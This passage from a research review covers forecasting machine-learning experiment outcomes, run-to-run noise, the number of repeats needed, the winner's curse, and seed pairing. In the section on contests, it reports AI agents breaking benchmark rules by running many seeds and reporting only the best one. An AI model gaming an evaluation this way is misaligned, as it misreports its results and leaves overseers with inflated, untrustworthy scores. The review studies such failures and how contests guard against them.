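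Bansal and colleagues checked whether results depend on which model writes the code. Two models each programmed the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the 66 pairs of results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, including 25 with identical scores. This is weak evidence about seeds, since at least some of the code used a fixed seed, which both versions would have kept.

They also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When they drew a line through the predictions as a function of the actual changes, its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the rest, where they took 1 to be ideal. But a slope below 1 is what the best possible forecaster would produce too. Let f be the mean result given everything the forecaster knows, and Y the actual result. Then the covariance of f and Y equals the variance of f, so

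slope of f on Y = Var(f) / Var(Y) = R²

A forecaster of this kind with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. In the reverse regression, the actual change rose by only about 0.80 standard deviations (0.49 / 0.61) for each additional standard deviation that Opus 5.5 predicted, and by about 0.62 for Kimi K3. Shrinking these forecasts a little toward the average would correct for this.

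More reasoning raised the R² of Opus 5.5's forecasts from 0.35 to 0.49. Reasoning can't predict random variation in a later run, so the forecasts made with less reasoning must have contained a good deal of avoidable error. GPT-6 Astra's R² of 0.02 on identifying leaves also can't be due to noise alone, because Opus 5.5 forecast the same results much better.

### What earlier experiments add

Wang and colleagues tested the use of results from earlier experiments in the same or a similar setting, which a forecaster facing a new task lacks. Their 2,653 records come from nine settings. Six involve pretraining small models, two involve later training in mathematics and programming, and one involves making a finished model run faster. In each setting, every experiment changes the same reference recipe, and its gain is the improvement over the reference's score.

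Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as their main forecaster. It predicted the gains from changes whose results it hadn't seen, first without any records and then with them. They compared the predicted and measured rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between ranks. In five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In five pretraining settings, using records from only the other four raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

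Two simpler statistical methods given the same records usually did worse. One looks up the most similar earlier changes and predicts their median gain. For a variant of the Muon optimizer in a setting called Nanochat, it predicted an improvement of 0.018 BPB because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, but the variant made BPB worse by 0.036. Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, so there was less to gain from switching to a variant. Opus 5 accounted for this and, without any records, predicted that BPB would get worse by 0.035.

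Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models as forecasters in a setting with a small Olmo 3 model (OLMo3-100M). Their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best one without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

Past records can't predict the random variation in the next run, so the errors removed by using them must have come from the forecasters. An outside observer could easily have mistaken those errors for noise. The correlation of 0.90 also implies that the noise ceiling in that setting is about 0.90 or higher.

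### Forecast errors compared with measured noise

Wang and colleagues also trained some of the reference recipes repeatedly, and the spread of those runs gives an estimate of the noise floor. They retrained and retested the mathematics reference 21 times and found a standard deviation (σ) of 0.586 percentage points. If the noise is normally distributed, the lowest achievable mean absolute error is 0.80σ, or 0.47 points. With records, the forecaster missed by 0.91 points.

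It would be wrong to conclude that half of the forecaster's error is noise, because the two kinds of error add as squares. If the forecaster's own errors are also normal and average zero, then

noise share of squared error = (noise floor / average absolute error)²

For mathematics this gives 26 percent. The table shows the same calculation for each setting in which Wang and colleagues measured σ. Pretraining values are in BPB, mathematics values are in percentage points and speed values are in tokens per second.

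| Setting and source of records | σ | Reference runs | Noise floor | Error without records | Error with records | Noise share with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same setting | 0.586 | 21 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.91 | 26% |
| Speed, same setting | 0.560 | 4 | 0.45 | 13.19 | 1.34 | 11% |
| OLMo3-100M, same setting | 0.0054 | 3 | 0.0043 | 0.0293 | 0.0203 | 5% |
| OLMo3-100M, other settings | 0.0054 | 3 | 0.0043 | 0.0111 | 0.0093 | 22% |
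| OLMo3-190M, other settings | 0.0052 | 3 | 0.0041 | 0.0079 | 0.0086 | 23% |
| Qwen3, other settings | 0.0051 | 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 27% |
| Marin, other settings | 0.0034 | 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0094 | 0.0082 | 11% |
| Nanochat, other settings | 0.0057 | 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0279 | 0.0270 | 3% |

In the four most favorable cases, the average error is about twice the floor, and noise makes up roughly a quarter of the squared error. The other cases in the table are further from the floor. OLMo3-100M appears twice with very different errors because the two tests used different sets of changes. Even without records, the average error was 0.0293 on one set and 0.0111 on the other, so the choice of set affected the error more than the records did.

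No σ is available for the programming setting, where forecasts made with records had an average error of 4.17 points. If σ was near 1 point, as in the 7-billion-weight runs of *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the noise floor would be 0.8 points and noise would account for only about 4 percent of the squared error.

These figures rest on several assumptions. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of only the reference recipes, and they warn that it doesn't give the variance of each changed recipe. A change that makes training unstable could make σ much larger. In the speed setting, a configuration that damages the model's predictions too much gets a speed of zero, so a forecaster who fails to predict this makes a huge error that has little to do with noise.

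Large errors of this kind also violate the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If a few very large misses dominate the squared error, noise makes up less of it than the table suggests. On the other experiments, the same forecaster may be closer to the noise limit than the average error implies.

The calculation also treats the reference's score as fixed. If that score came from a single run, noise in that run would shift every gain in the setting by the same amount. A forecaster who couldn't detect the shift would have an expected squared error of 2σ² instead of σ². The floor for mathematics would then rise to 0.66 points, and noise would account for about 53 percent of the squared error. A forecaster with earlier records is less likely to miss the shift, because they could notice that all the gains seem too high or too low.

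The estimates of σ are also uncertain. With 21 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mathematics σ is 0.45 to 0.85 points, which puts the noise share between 15 and 55 percent. An estimate from three runs is far less precise. But the five pretraining estimates are similar, and if the true σ is the same in all five, pooling them gives 0.0050 BPB with an interval of 0.0035 to 0.0088. Noise would then account for between about a tenth and two thirds of the squared error in the four pretraining settings other than Nanochat.

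Noise also affects tests of how well a forecaster chooses experiments. Wang and colleagues had forecasters pick 3 of 16 candidate changes and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. Over the five pretraining settings, records from other settings reduced the average shortfall from 0.0025 to 0.0012 BPB. Both numbers are well below σ. Luck probably accounts for part of the best measured score, so even a forecaster who knew every candidate's true average would sometimes fall short.

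### A test with its own noise floor

*TasteVal* includes a forecasting test and measures the noise in the test experiments themselves. The test uses 1,173 experiments that human experts and AI systems designed while trying to improve scores on four tasks. The forecaster reads the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments in the series with their scores, then predicts the new experiment's score.

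To make the tasks comparable, the researchers divided each absolute error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the series, so an error of 1 equals that average change. They capped each value at 2 so that a few very bad forecasts couldn't dominate the average. Always predicting that the most recent score would repeat would give an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far would give 0.561.

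To estimate the floor, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new training seeds. From these results, they calculated that a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would still miss by 0.211. This is a lower limit because the reruns leave out variation from the coding agent, which could have correctly turned each original experiment's written description into a program in more than one way.

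The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error near 0.41. By the same formula, noise would make up about 26 percent of their squared error. This figure is rough because of the capping and because noise differs between tasks, but it agrees with the result for mathematics, which came from other experiments and a different way of measuring noise.

Error on this test has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continues, models would close 90 percent of the gap to the measured noise floor by about October 2030. The fitted curve levels off at that floor, so the date depends on the floor being right. If the coding agent adds much variation, error will level off sooner and at a higher value.

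### Which problems reinforcement learning will fix

A forecaster may also want to predict what a model will learn, beyond its overall score. Duan studied this with 18 models trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, from one of two base models with 1.5 billion weights. The goal was to predict how much the success rate would rise on each of a set of competition mathematics problems that the base model solved less than a tenth of the time.

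Duan tested how well signals available before training predict the average gains, for which the noise ceiling is about 0.9. The signals included how often the base model solves a problem, the probability it assigns to a correct solution, and how often a larger model succeeds. The best signal or combination captured 0.30 of the explainable variance for one base model and 0.24 for the other. Explainable variance excludes noise, so most of the shortfall comes from the forecasting method.

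The signals predicted the final success rate better than the change in success rate, capturing 0.54 and 0.58 of the explainable variance. The final rate is easier to forecast because a model's ability before training strongly predicts its ability afterward. But the change is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to run an experiment, so high accuracy on final scores can make a forecaster look better than it is.

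The ceiling of 0.9 applies to an average over many models. For a single model, the part of the gain that all runs share accounts for only 28% of the variance with one base model and 36% with the other. A forecast that matched this shared part exactly would therefore have a correlation of about 0.53 with a single new run of the first base model and 0.60 with one of the second. Sampling of the answers accounts for only 5% and 7% of the variance, and differences between individual runs account for the rest, about 67% and 57%.

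The runs also differ in data and algorithm, so this remainder isn't all seed noise, and a forecaster who knew the data and algorithm could in principle predict part of it. Duan's ceiling therefore applies to a forecaster who knows the base model and the problem but not the new recipe. It could be higher for one who also knows the recipe.

Results from an earlier run predict a new run's gains better than any of the signals do. For the two base models, the gains of one existing model from a different family had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 with those of a new run, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the signals combined. For the first base model, the average of seven other runs reached a correlation of 0.67. This is about the highest that a forecaster who doesn't know the new recipe could reach, because the eight runs share 0.45 of their variance when models that descend from one another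 are included, and the square root of 0.45 is 0.67.

As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the forecasters lacked evidence about the particular system. The two base models improved on quite different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25 between their average gains. A model trained on descriptions of the problems, such as their topic and number of steps, captured only 2% of the explainable variance.

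### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Forecasters can also gather evidence from small pilot experiments, though the results of these are noisy too. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) added a forecaster to a research agent to choose which of the agent's proposals to run. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the forecaster only read the proposals and earlier solutions, and to 0.729 when it could also run pilots.

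Heineman and colleagues measured how often two training datasets rank in the same order with small models as with larger ones, and they call this share decision accuracy. They compared 25 datasets using models with 60 million to about a billion weights.

Noise enters this comparison twice, since an unlucky run at either size can reverse the order. Suppose the effect is d at both sizes and σ is the same. Each size then shows the true order with probability p = Φ(d / (σ√2)), and the two orders match with probability

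p² + (1 − p)²

If d equals σ, the two orders match only 64 percent of the time, even though the small models' average ranking is correct. If d is 2σ, they match 86 percent of the time. Low decision accuracy therefore doesn't prove that results fail to carry over to larger models.

The choice of measure can greatly affect decision accuracy. When models with 150 million weights were used to predict the ranking of billion-weight models on a set of mathematics problems, decision accuracy was 51 percent for the share of correct answers, about the same as a coin toss. It was 90 percent for the BPB of the correct solutions, which depends less on chance in models this small. Using BPB improved decision accuracy on 90 percent of the benchmarks. These results show how well the small models predict the large models' BPB, so someone who needs to know how many problems a large model will solve still has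 to estimate that number from its BPB.

Heineman and colleagues also tried to predict the scores of a 13-billion-weight model from a series of smaller ones. They fitted one curve that predicts loss from model size and training length, and another that predicts the benchmark score from the loss. Across 30 benchmarks, the noise among the large model's last 30 checkpoints accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the size of the prediction errors. Benchmarks with noisy scores may also be harder to fit with a smooth curve, so the 43 percent is not the share of the error caused by noise.

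The large model's checkpoint noise may set a lower limit on prediction error, so any smaller error would be due to luck. Prediction errors on four benchmarks were about 2 to 3 percent, but the amount of noise varied widely. On the less noisy benchmarks, the error is more likely to come from a real fault in the curve. The limit may be higher for a new run with another seed.

Averaging each small model's last few checkpoints reduces some of this noise with little extra compute. It lowered the prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. For an average of six mathematics tasks, measured in BPB, the error fell from 11.3 to 2.3 percent. On ARC-Challenge's science questions it stayed at 8.4 percent, so checkpoint noise in the small models wasn't the main source of error there. Averaging checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average only from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.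 Much of the remaining disagreement must come from seeds, which this averaging can't remove, or from real differences between small and large models.

### How much better forecasts could get

Where researchers have measured both noise and forecasting error, the best estimate is that noise makes up about a quarter of the squared error in the most favorable settings and a tenth or less in several others. The rest comes from the forecaster's mistakes. These estimates are very uncertain. Noise could account for half or more of the squared error in the most favorable settings if the reference scores happened to fall unusually far from their averages, or if the run-to-run standard deviation (σ) is higher than the few reruns suggest.

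In mathematics, removing all the noise from the results would reduce the average error from 0.91 to about 0.78 points, while a forecaster who made no mistakes of their own would reduce it to 0.47. At present, better forecasts would therefore help more than less noisy experiments, and using past records is the improvement with the strongest evidence.

Noise would account for a larger share of the error as forecasters improve. If they halved the part of their error that isn't due to noise in the mathematics setting, the average miss would fall to about 0.61 points, and noise would make up about 59 percent of the squared error. Further progress would then be hard to see in a test that runs each experiment once. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models or short experiments, and the tests contain few recipes near the point where some runs acquire an ability and others don't. Near such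 a point, the noise floor could be many times higher than the one estimated from these repeated reference runs.

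## How many repeats it takes to tell an improvement from luck

To test whether a change to a recipe helps, one can train the old and new versions several times each and compare their average scores. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to σ, the standard deviation of scores across runs.

### The number of runs per recipe

Suppose each recipe gets n runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

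SE = σ × √(2/n)

If the change does nothing, the measured difference will still be more than 1.96 SE from zero 5 percent of the time. Researchers usually accept this risk of a false alarm, the 5 percent significance level, and disregard smaller differences. They also want a good chance of detecting a real effect. This chance is the experiment's power, and a common target is 80 percent. Since 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, the true effect Δ must be 0.84 SE beyond the cutoff:

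Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Both recipes need n runs, so the whole comparison takes twice as many. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many.

The handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning with a σ of 5 points. The table adds pretraining loss, using the σ that Sengupta measured in small models.

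| Training | σ | Effect | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5 points | 5 points | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 points | 3 points | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 points | 2 points | 99 |
| Pretraining loss | 0.0036 nats | 0.02 nats | 1 |
| Pretraining loss | 0.0036 nats | 0.005 nats | 9 |

One run of each recipe is enough to detect the 0.02-nat effect only because Sengupta had already established σ from repeated runs. An experimenter who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about one more run per recipe than the formula gives, and at least two in total for each recipe.

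With three runs of each recipe, an effect must be about 2.3σ for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. That is 11 points if σ is 5. Verma concludes that most small gains reported for reinforcement learning would not survive such a calculation. Stable recipes take far fewer runs to compare. If σ is 1 point, four runs of each recipe are enough to detect a gain of 2 points.

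The formula assumes that both recipes are equally noisy. If they aren't, 8(σ_A² + σ_B²) replaces 16σ². In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) trained small language models for five minutes each and found that σ was 0.011 BPB for the original recipe, 0.035 with half the batch size, 0.045 with half the depth, and 0.112 with both changes. Before training ten models of each version, they predicted in writing that the results would show the two changes helping more together than separately. The prediction failed because the measured extra benefit was 0.071 BPB with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.155, which included zero.

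Comparing recipes takes especially many runs when each run either succeeds or fails. If p is the chance of success, each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and detecting a rise in p from 50 to 70 percent takes about 90 runs per recipe.

### When agents skip the repeats

Programs like Karpathy's keep a change if it improves the score of a single run. To see how often such a check would accept a useless change, Zanolini and Le renamed a variable in the training code, a change that can't affect the model. They trained the renamed version 20 times and compared each run with a fresh run of the original. The renamed version scored better in 8 of the 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 10.

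They also tried a stricter check, with three runs on each side and a required gain of 0.031 BPB. It rejected the renamed version in all six comparisons. At the σ of 0.016 BPB they measured for this recipe, the check should accept a useless change about 1 percent of the time. At 0.038, their average over several recipes, the rate rises to 16 percent. At that higher rate, an agent that submitted ten useless changes would have an 82 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

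When few ideas work, even a modest rate of false alarms can outnumber the real improvements. Suppose one proposed change in ten helps, by an amount equal to σ, and the rest do nothing. If we run each recipe once and accept every change that scores better than the baseline, we accept 76 percent of the helpful changes and 50 percent of the useless ones, so only about 14 percent of the accepted changes are real improvements. With 16 runs of each recipe and a cutoff of 1.96 SE, about 78 percent of the accepted changes are real.

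*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of eight attempts by AI agents to improve a training-speed record in a real contest. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, only 16 percent truly beat the best result so far in the same attempt, a share close to the lower of the figures above. The agents still built later experiments on 91 percent of their claimed improvements. In total, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60 percent) built on a win that wasn't real.

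Shi and colleagues report that retraining the same configuration changed the loss by more than most of the agents' modifications did. The agents' judgments were still somewhat informative, since only 1 percent of the experiments they judged to be failures were real improvements. But mistaking a useless or harmful change for an improvement can waste more than one run, because later experiments build on it.

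### The winner's curse

A result chosen because it is high usually overstates its true value, an effect called the winner's curse. If an agent tests ten useless changes once each, the best score will on average be 1.54σ above the recipe's true mean. With 100 such changes, it will be 2.51σ above, which is 12.5 points if σ is 5.

A minimum gain for acceptance has the same effect. Let D be the measured difference between two recipes, with a true effect Δ and standard error s, and let c be the smallest gain that counts as an improvement. Zanolini and Le give the average of the accepted results:

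average accepted D = Δ + s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − Δ)/s

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve below it. Useless changes that pass with c = 0 have an average apparent gain of 0.80s. Raising c to one standard error cuts the share of useless changes that pass from 50 to 16 percent, but raises the average apparent gain of those that pass to 1.53s. Zanolini and Le simulated a contest in which the accepted gains added up to more than twice their true total.

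Testing for statistical significance doesn't remove this bias. If a change truly adds 2 points and σ is 5, the difference between two single runs must be at least 13.9 points to be significant, about seven times the real gain. About one in five significant results would have the wrong sign.

The remedy is to train the winner again with new seeds and estimate its gain only from the new runs. Nobody selected those runs for being lucky, so their average is unbiased. The baseline needs new runs too, because a stored record is often a lucky result. If the record is the best of 20 runs of one recipe, a new recipe that is better by σ will beat it in a single run only 22 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent against a fresh run of the old recipe. Comparing with a stored record therefore accepts fewer useless changes but also rejects most small improvements.

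Choosing among checkpoints carries the same risk. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7 percent on a test with about 36 trivia questions. On 500 questions it scored 55.6 percent, and its lead disappeared.

### How contests guard against seed selection

An entrant can also exploit noise on purpose by running one recipe with many seeds and reporting only the best result. Shi and colleagues found AI agents doing this in a benchmark where the agents fine-tune small language models. Picking the best seed accounted for three of the four rule violations by OpenAI's GPT models.

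The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents competing in a version where entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The goal is to reach a fixed validation loss in the fewest training steps. Results must clear a statistical noise floor so that entrants can't set a record by picking a lucky seed.

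In about 10,000 runs, the agents got down to 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the best human result of 2,990. Because the gain was so small, ruling out luck took many repeats. A progress report on the agents lists 31 runs for one candidate at 2,950 steps and 8 for another at 2,949.

Averaging over runs helps only if speedrun entrants report all of them. Zanolini and Le point out that entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. An entrant who posted the best 8 of 100 runs would make a recipe look about 1.9σ better than it is.

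Organizers can prevent this by rerunning each entry with seeds chosen after submission. Zanolini and Le describe a contest to improve a circuit for quantum computers. Its test inputs depended on the exact file submitted, so entrants could search for favorable inputs by changing a number that had no effect on the circuit. Of the 400 accepted entries, 19 changed only that number. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission, from a source of randomness that entrants can't influence.

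### Pairing recipes by seed

Experimenters can sometimes get a clearer result from the same number of runs by training both recipes with the same seeds and comparing them within each seed. If a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other, much of the luck cancels out. Let ρ be the correlation between the two recipes' scores across seeds. Then

variance of the difference within a seed = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

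number of seeds needed ≈ 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)²

Pairing runs by seed worked well for the benchmark average in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. The standard deviation between runs (σ) was 0.25 points, so the gains from bracket training would have had a standard deviation of about 0.36 points if the paired runs were unrelated. It was only 0.12, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.9 between paired runs. That would reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of ten, though three seeds give only a rough estimate.

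Pairing didn't help with another measure of the same models, their loss on texts that repeat an earlier list of nouns. Without bracket training, the standard deviation over seeds was 0.025 nats, so differences between unrelated runs would have had a standard deviation of 0.035. The paired differences had a larger one, 0.044. Bracket training improved this loss with two seeds and made it worse with the third.

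Pairing runs by seed fails when a seed that is lucky under the old recipe isn't lucky under the new one. Training can amplify the change in recipe until the two runs are very different, and a change to the network's shape can alter even the starting weights, as in Thomas's runs. Luck in the choice of training texts is more likely to carry over, because both models train on the same texts.

Zanolini and Le's experiment with batch size and depth fits this explanation. They used the same ten seeds for all four versions, and the seeds changed only the initial weights. With runs paired by seed, the standard error of the extra benefit from combining the changes was 0.037 BPB, only slightly lower than the 0.040 it would have been if the runs had been unrelated.

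Pairing can be a slight disadvantage with very few seeds because it leaves less data for estimating the noise. With three runs of each recipe, a paired difference must exceed 4.3 estimated standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level, while an unpaired difference must exceed 2.8.

### Reducing the noise in each score

Averaging checkpoints reduces the fluctuations within a run. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) average the weights of the most recent checkpoints and test the resulting model, while training continues from the latest checkpoint. Neighboring checkpoints have much in common, so averaging N of them reduces the variance by less than the factor of N that independent fluctuations would give. If every pair has correlation c, the variance falls to (1 + (N − 1)c)/N of its original value, which is 60 percent for five checkpoints with a correlation of 0.5.

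The method was judged by how steadily scores rose during training, measured as the rank correlation between score and training step. For a model with a billion weights, the average correlation over four mathematics and programming tests rose from 0.64 with single checkpoints to 0.79 with averages of five.

Researchers can also average the checkpoints' scores instead of their weights. The study of bracket training did this for 12 combinations of model size and training data. In half of them, the effect of bracket training on the grammar test BLiMP had the opposite sign when measured from the last checkpoint alone rather than from the average of six checkpoints. The sign of the effect on the average of the ordinary benchmarks never changed. Averaging scores or weights can't remove luck that affected the whole run, so neither method replaces training with new seeds.

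Larger test sets reduce the part of σ that comes from luck on individual questions. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, Verma gives a 95 percent margin of error of 16.3 points with 36 questions, 4.4 points with 500 and 3.1 points with 1,000. More questions would remove most of the spread among Jordan's image classifiers, but much less of the spread among the search models of Ma and colleagues, which varied even on a very long test.

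A continuous measure such as loss often needs fewer runs than a count of right answers, because it also reflects progress too small to change an answer. If run scores follow a normal distribution, for example, detecting a small shift takes about 57 percent more runs when someone records only whether each score is above the median. Yes-or-no scoring can discard far more information on hard benchmarks, where small models get almost every answer wrong. This helps explain BPB's advantage in Heineman and colleagues' comparison of datasets.

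A less noisy measure is useful only if it is still relevant to the original question. Wang and colleagues also recommend giving a model several attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This can make scores steadier, but it measures something different from success on the first attempt. In one of Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three.

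Some changes to the training setup lower σ. Verma found that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format reduced σ to about a third. Because the number of runs needed depends on σ², the change cut that number from 56 to about 7, each with a different seed. A result from these runs applies to 4-bit training, and anyone planning to use the usual format would have to check that it carries over.

### Using each run in several comparisons

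Testing changes one at a time is inefficient because each run of a changed recipe helps measure only that change. A factorial design tests combinations of changes, so every run helps measure the effect of every change. Sengupta's five changes can be combined in 32 ways, and testing 16 of those combinations with two seeds each took 32 runs.

The 16 combinations are balanced, so each change is present in half of the runs and absent from the other half. The other changes are equally common in both halves, so their average effects cancel out. The estimated effect of a change is the difference between two averages of 16 runs, and with a σ of 0.0036 nats its standard error is 0.0013 nats. To reach the same precision by testing one change at a time, Sengupta would have needed 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of each changed recipe, or 96 in total.

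Sengupta used the same runs to check 15 effects, including interactions between pairs of changes. Checking that many effects makes at least one false alarm much more likely, so Sengupta used a stricter cutoff of 0.0043 nats. A cutoff of about 0.0027 nats would have been enough for a single comparison.

Fitting a trend through many runs uses them in a similar way, because each run helps determine the whole curve. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a study of training coding agents cheaply, used such curves as an extra check on findings it had also tested with several seeds.

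Sengupta ran only half of the combinations, so the design can't separate the effect of one change from the joint effect of the other four. More repeats would not help, because separating the two effects requires the combinations that Sengupta didn't run.

The measured effect is also an average over many recipes. Adding the attention gate to the plain baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in one run, but across the 16 combinations the gate raised the loss by an average of 0.002. The recipe with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. Sengupta would have to train a combination that the design left out to find out whether removing the gate from that recipe would lower the loss further.

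## Whether noise means that experiments must be run and not forecast

Chance affects the result of every training run, so it may seem that no forecast could ever replace an experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an imagined sceptic the line "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." An argument from noise would support that view:

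1. Outcomes vary even given everything that anyone knows before the run.
2. This variation is large compared with the effects that matter.
3. Running an experiment supplies something that forecasting cannot.
4. Researchers therefore have to run some experiments, and run them repeatedly.

In practice, outcomes vary from run to run in almost all training. On deterministic hardware the seed fixes the result, but working out that result takes the same computation as the run.

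A more useful objection is that researchers can also forecast a run partway through. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first 20 percent of each of 682 real training runs, along with its settings and code, and had them predict the rest. A pilot study used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose which run to continue in each group of related pretraining runs. The chosen runs ended very close to the best final loss in their groups, and this took 34 to 43 percent less training than getting that close by keeping whichever runs were ahead at the time.

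### Whether the noise is large compared with the effects

Run-to-run noise is sometimes clearly too small to hide an effect. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the average gain from bracket training was several times the spread between runs. In other settings, the noise is much larger. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes training a model to make a particular click on a screen, which the untrained model never made. In one test, five runs of the same method made the click 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of the time. With that much variation, a single run would show the correct direction of a typical published improvement only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

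Even when noise is large, choosing the wrong recipe may not cost much. Suppose someone trains two recipes once each and keeps the one that scores higher. If their true averages differ by Δ, the average loss from choosing wrongly is

expected loss = Δ × (1 − Φ(Δ / (σ√2)))

This peaks at about 0.24σ, when Δ is close to σ. It is lower for much smaller effects, where mistakes are common but do little harm, and for much larger ones, where mistakes do more harm but are rare.

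A person who only needs a good recipe can often tolerate noise, but someone who wants to claim that a change helps needs more certainty. So does an agent that will build hundreds of later experiments on the result.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of research agents that repeats only the experiments with doubtful results. The agents immediately accept a change that gains more than 2σ. If the gain is smaller, they train the changed version again with another seed and accept it only if both runs beat the current best. If the current best's recorded score equals its true average, this rule accepts about 26 percent of useless changes, compared with 50 percent when any gain in a single run is enough. It accepts 73 percent of changes that improve the true average by σ, compared with 84 percent under the single-run rule.

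### How many runs a forecast is worth

The main objection to the argument is that a single run suffers from the same noise. Someone choosing a recipe wants to know its average over many runs, and one run typically misses that average by σ. Let τ be the typical error of a forecast of the same average. The forecast is the better guide whenever τ is smaller than σ. Since averaging n runs reduces the squared error to σ²/n, a forecast is worth

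σ² / τ² runs

Wang and colleagues give the numbers for a real case, in which a model with 1.7 billion weights learned mathematics from its own solutions. With past records, their forecaster was off by 0.91 points on average. If its errors are normal and average zero, that corresponds to a mean squared error of 1.30. Noise, with a σ of 0.586, accounts for 0.34 of this. The remaining 0.96 is the forecaster's own mean squared error, which makes τ about 0.98 points.

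The forecast is therefore worth 0.34 / 0.96, or about a third of a run. One run is a better guide than the forecast, but using both is better still. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its squared error, which here gives the run 74 percent of the weight and the forecast 26 percent. If the two errors are independent, then

combined error = 1 / √(1/σ² + 1/τ²)

| Evidence about a recipe's average | Typical error (points) |
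|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 0.98 |
| One run | 0.59 |
| Forecast and one run | 0.50 |
| Two runs | 0.41 |
| Forecast and two runs | 0.38 |
| Sixteen runs | 0.15 |

The figure of a third of a run is rough, since the 95 percent confidence interval for σ alone gives a range of 0.2 to 1.2 runs. In the pretraining settings where Wang and colleagues measured σ, the same calculation gives values from 0.03 runs for Nanochat to 0.37 for Qwen3. Without past records, the mathematics forecast would be worth only a tenth of a run.

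A forecast worth only a third of a run can still save money. Wang and colleagues paid about $6.30 to forecast 16 candidates, or 39 cents each, while their mathematics experiments averaged 37 H100 hours, which cost about $112 at $3 an hour. But the forecasts also relied on the records of 180 earlier experiments, which would have taken about 6,700 H100 hours at that average, so forecasting can replace some runs only after others have been done.

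More noise makes a forecast worth more relative to a run, which weakens the argument that noisy experiments must be run and not forecast. If σ were 1.2 points and τ stayed at 0.98, the forecast would be worth 1.5 runs. Halving τ at the original σ would give about the same result.

The third premise is much stronger for repeated runs than for a single one. Random errors are independent across runs, so they average out, and sixteen runs reduce the error to 0.15 points. No forecaster with these records has come close to that. Asking the same forecaster sixteen times would help much less, because a mistaken belief about the recipe would affect every answer.

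### Choosing between recipes

Only averages matter for this choice. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* defines its target as the expected loss over random seeds and samples of text. This expected loss doesn't depend on the luck of a particular run, so noise doesn't in principle prevent forecasting it.

A forecast may be more useful for choosing between candidates than its value in runs suggests. If the forecaster overestimates each gain by half a point, the ranking of the candidates stays the same.

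Foster and colleagues tested how well a forecaster could substitute for running every candidate program. Their research agent wrote 15 candidates at each step, and the forecaster chose one to run. For comparison, they ran all 15 and kept the best, without counting the extra computing time. Running them all raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.748. Forecasts based on reading alone achieved about 42 percent of that improvement, and forecasts that also used small pilot experiments about 70 percent. Both kinds of forecast let the agent match its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

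Wang and colleagues also simulated an eight-round research project in which the forecaster could select 24 experiments in total. Access to records from the same setting raised the best gain the forecaster found by 15.8 percent, and access to records from other settings raised it by 11.6 percent.

These results support using forecasts to choose which experiments to run, but not to replace the experiments. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea ranked highest by their best forecaster would achieve on average about 70 percent of the best idea's gain, but they conclude that forecasts can't yet replace experiments. Their reason is the forecasters' limited accuracy, which could improve, rather than a limit set by noise.

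### Knowing one particular model

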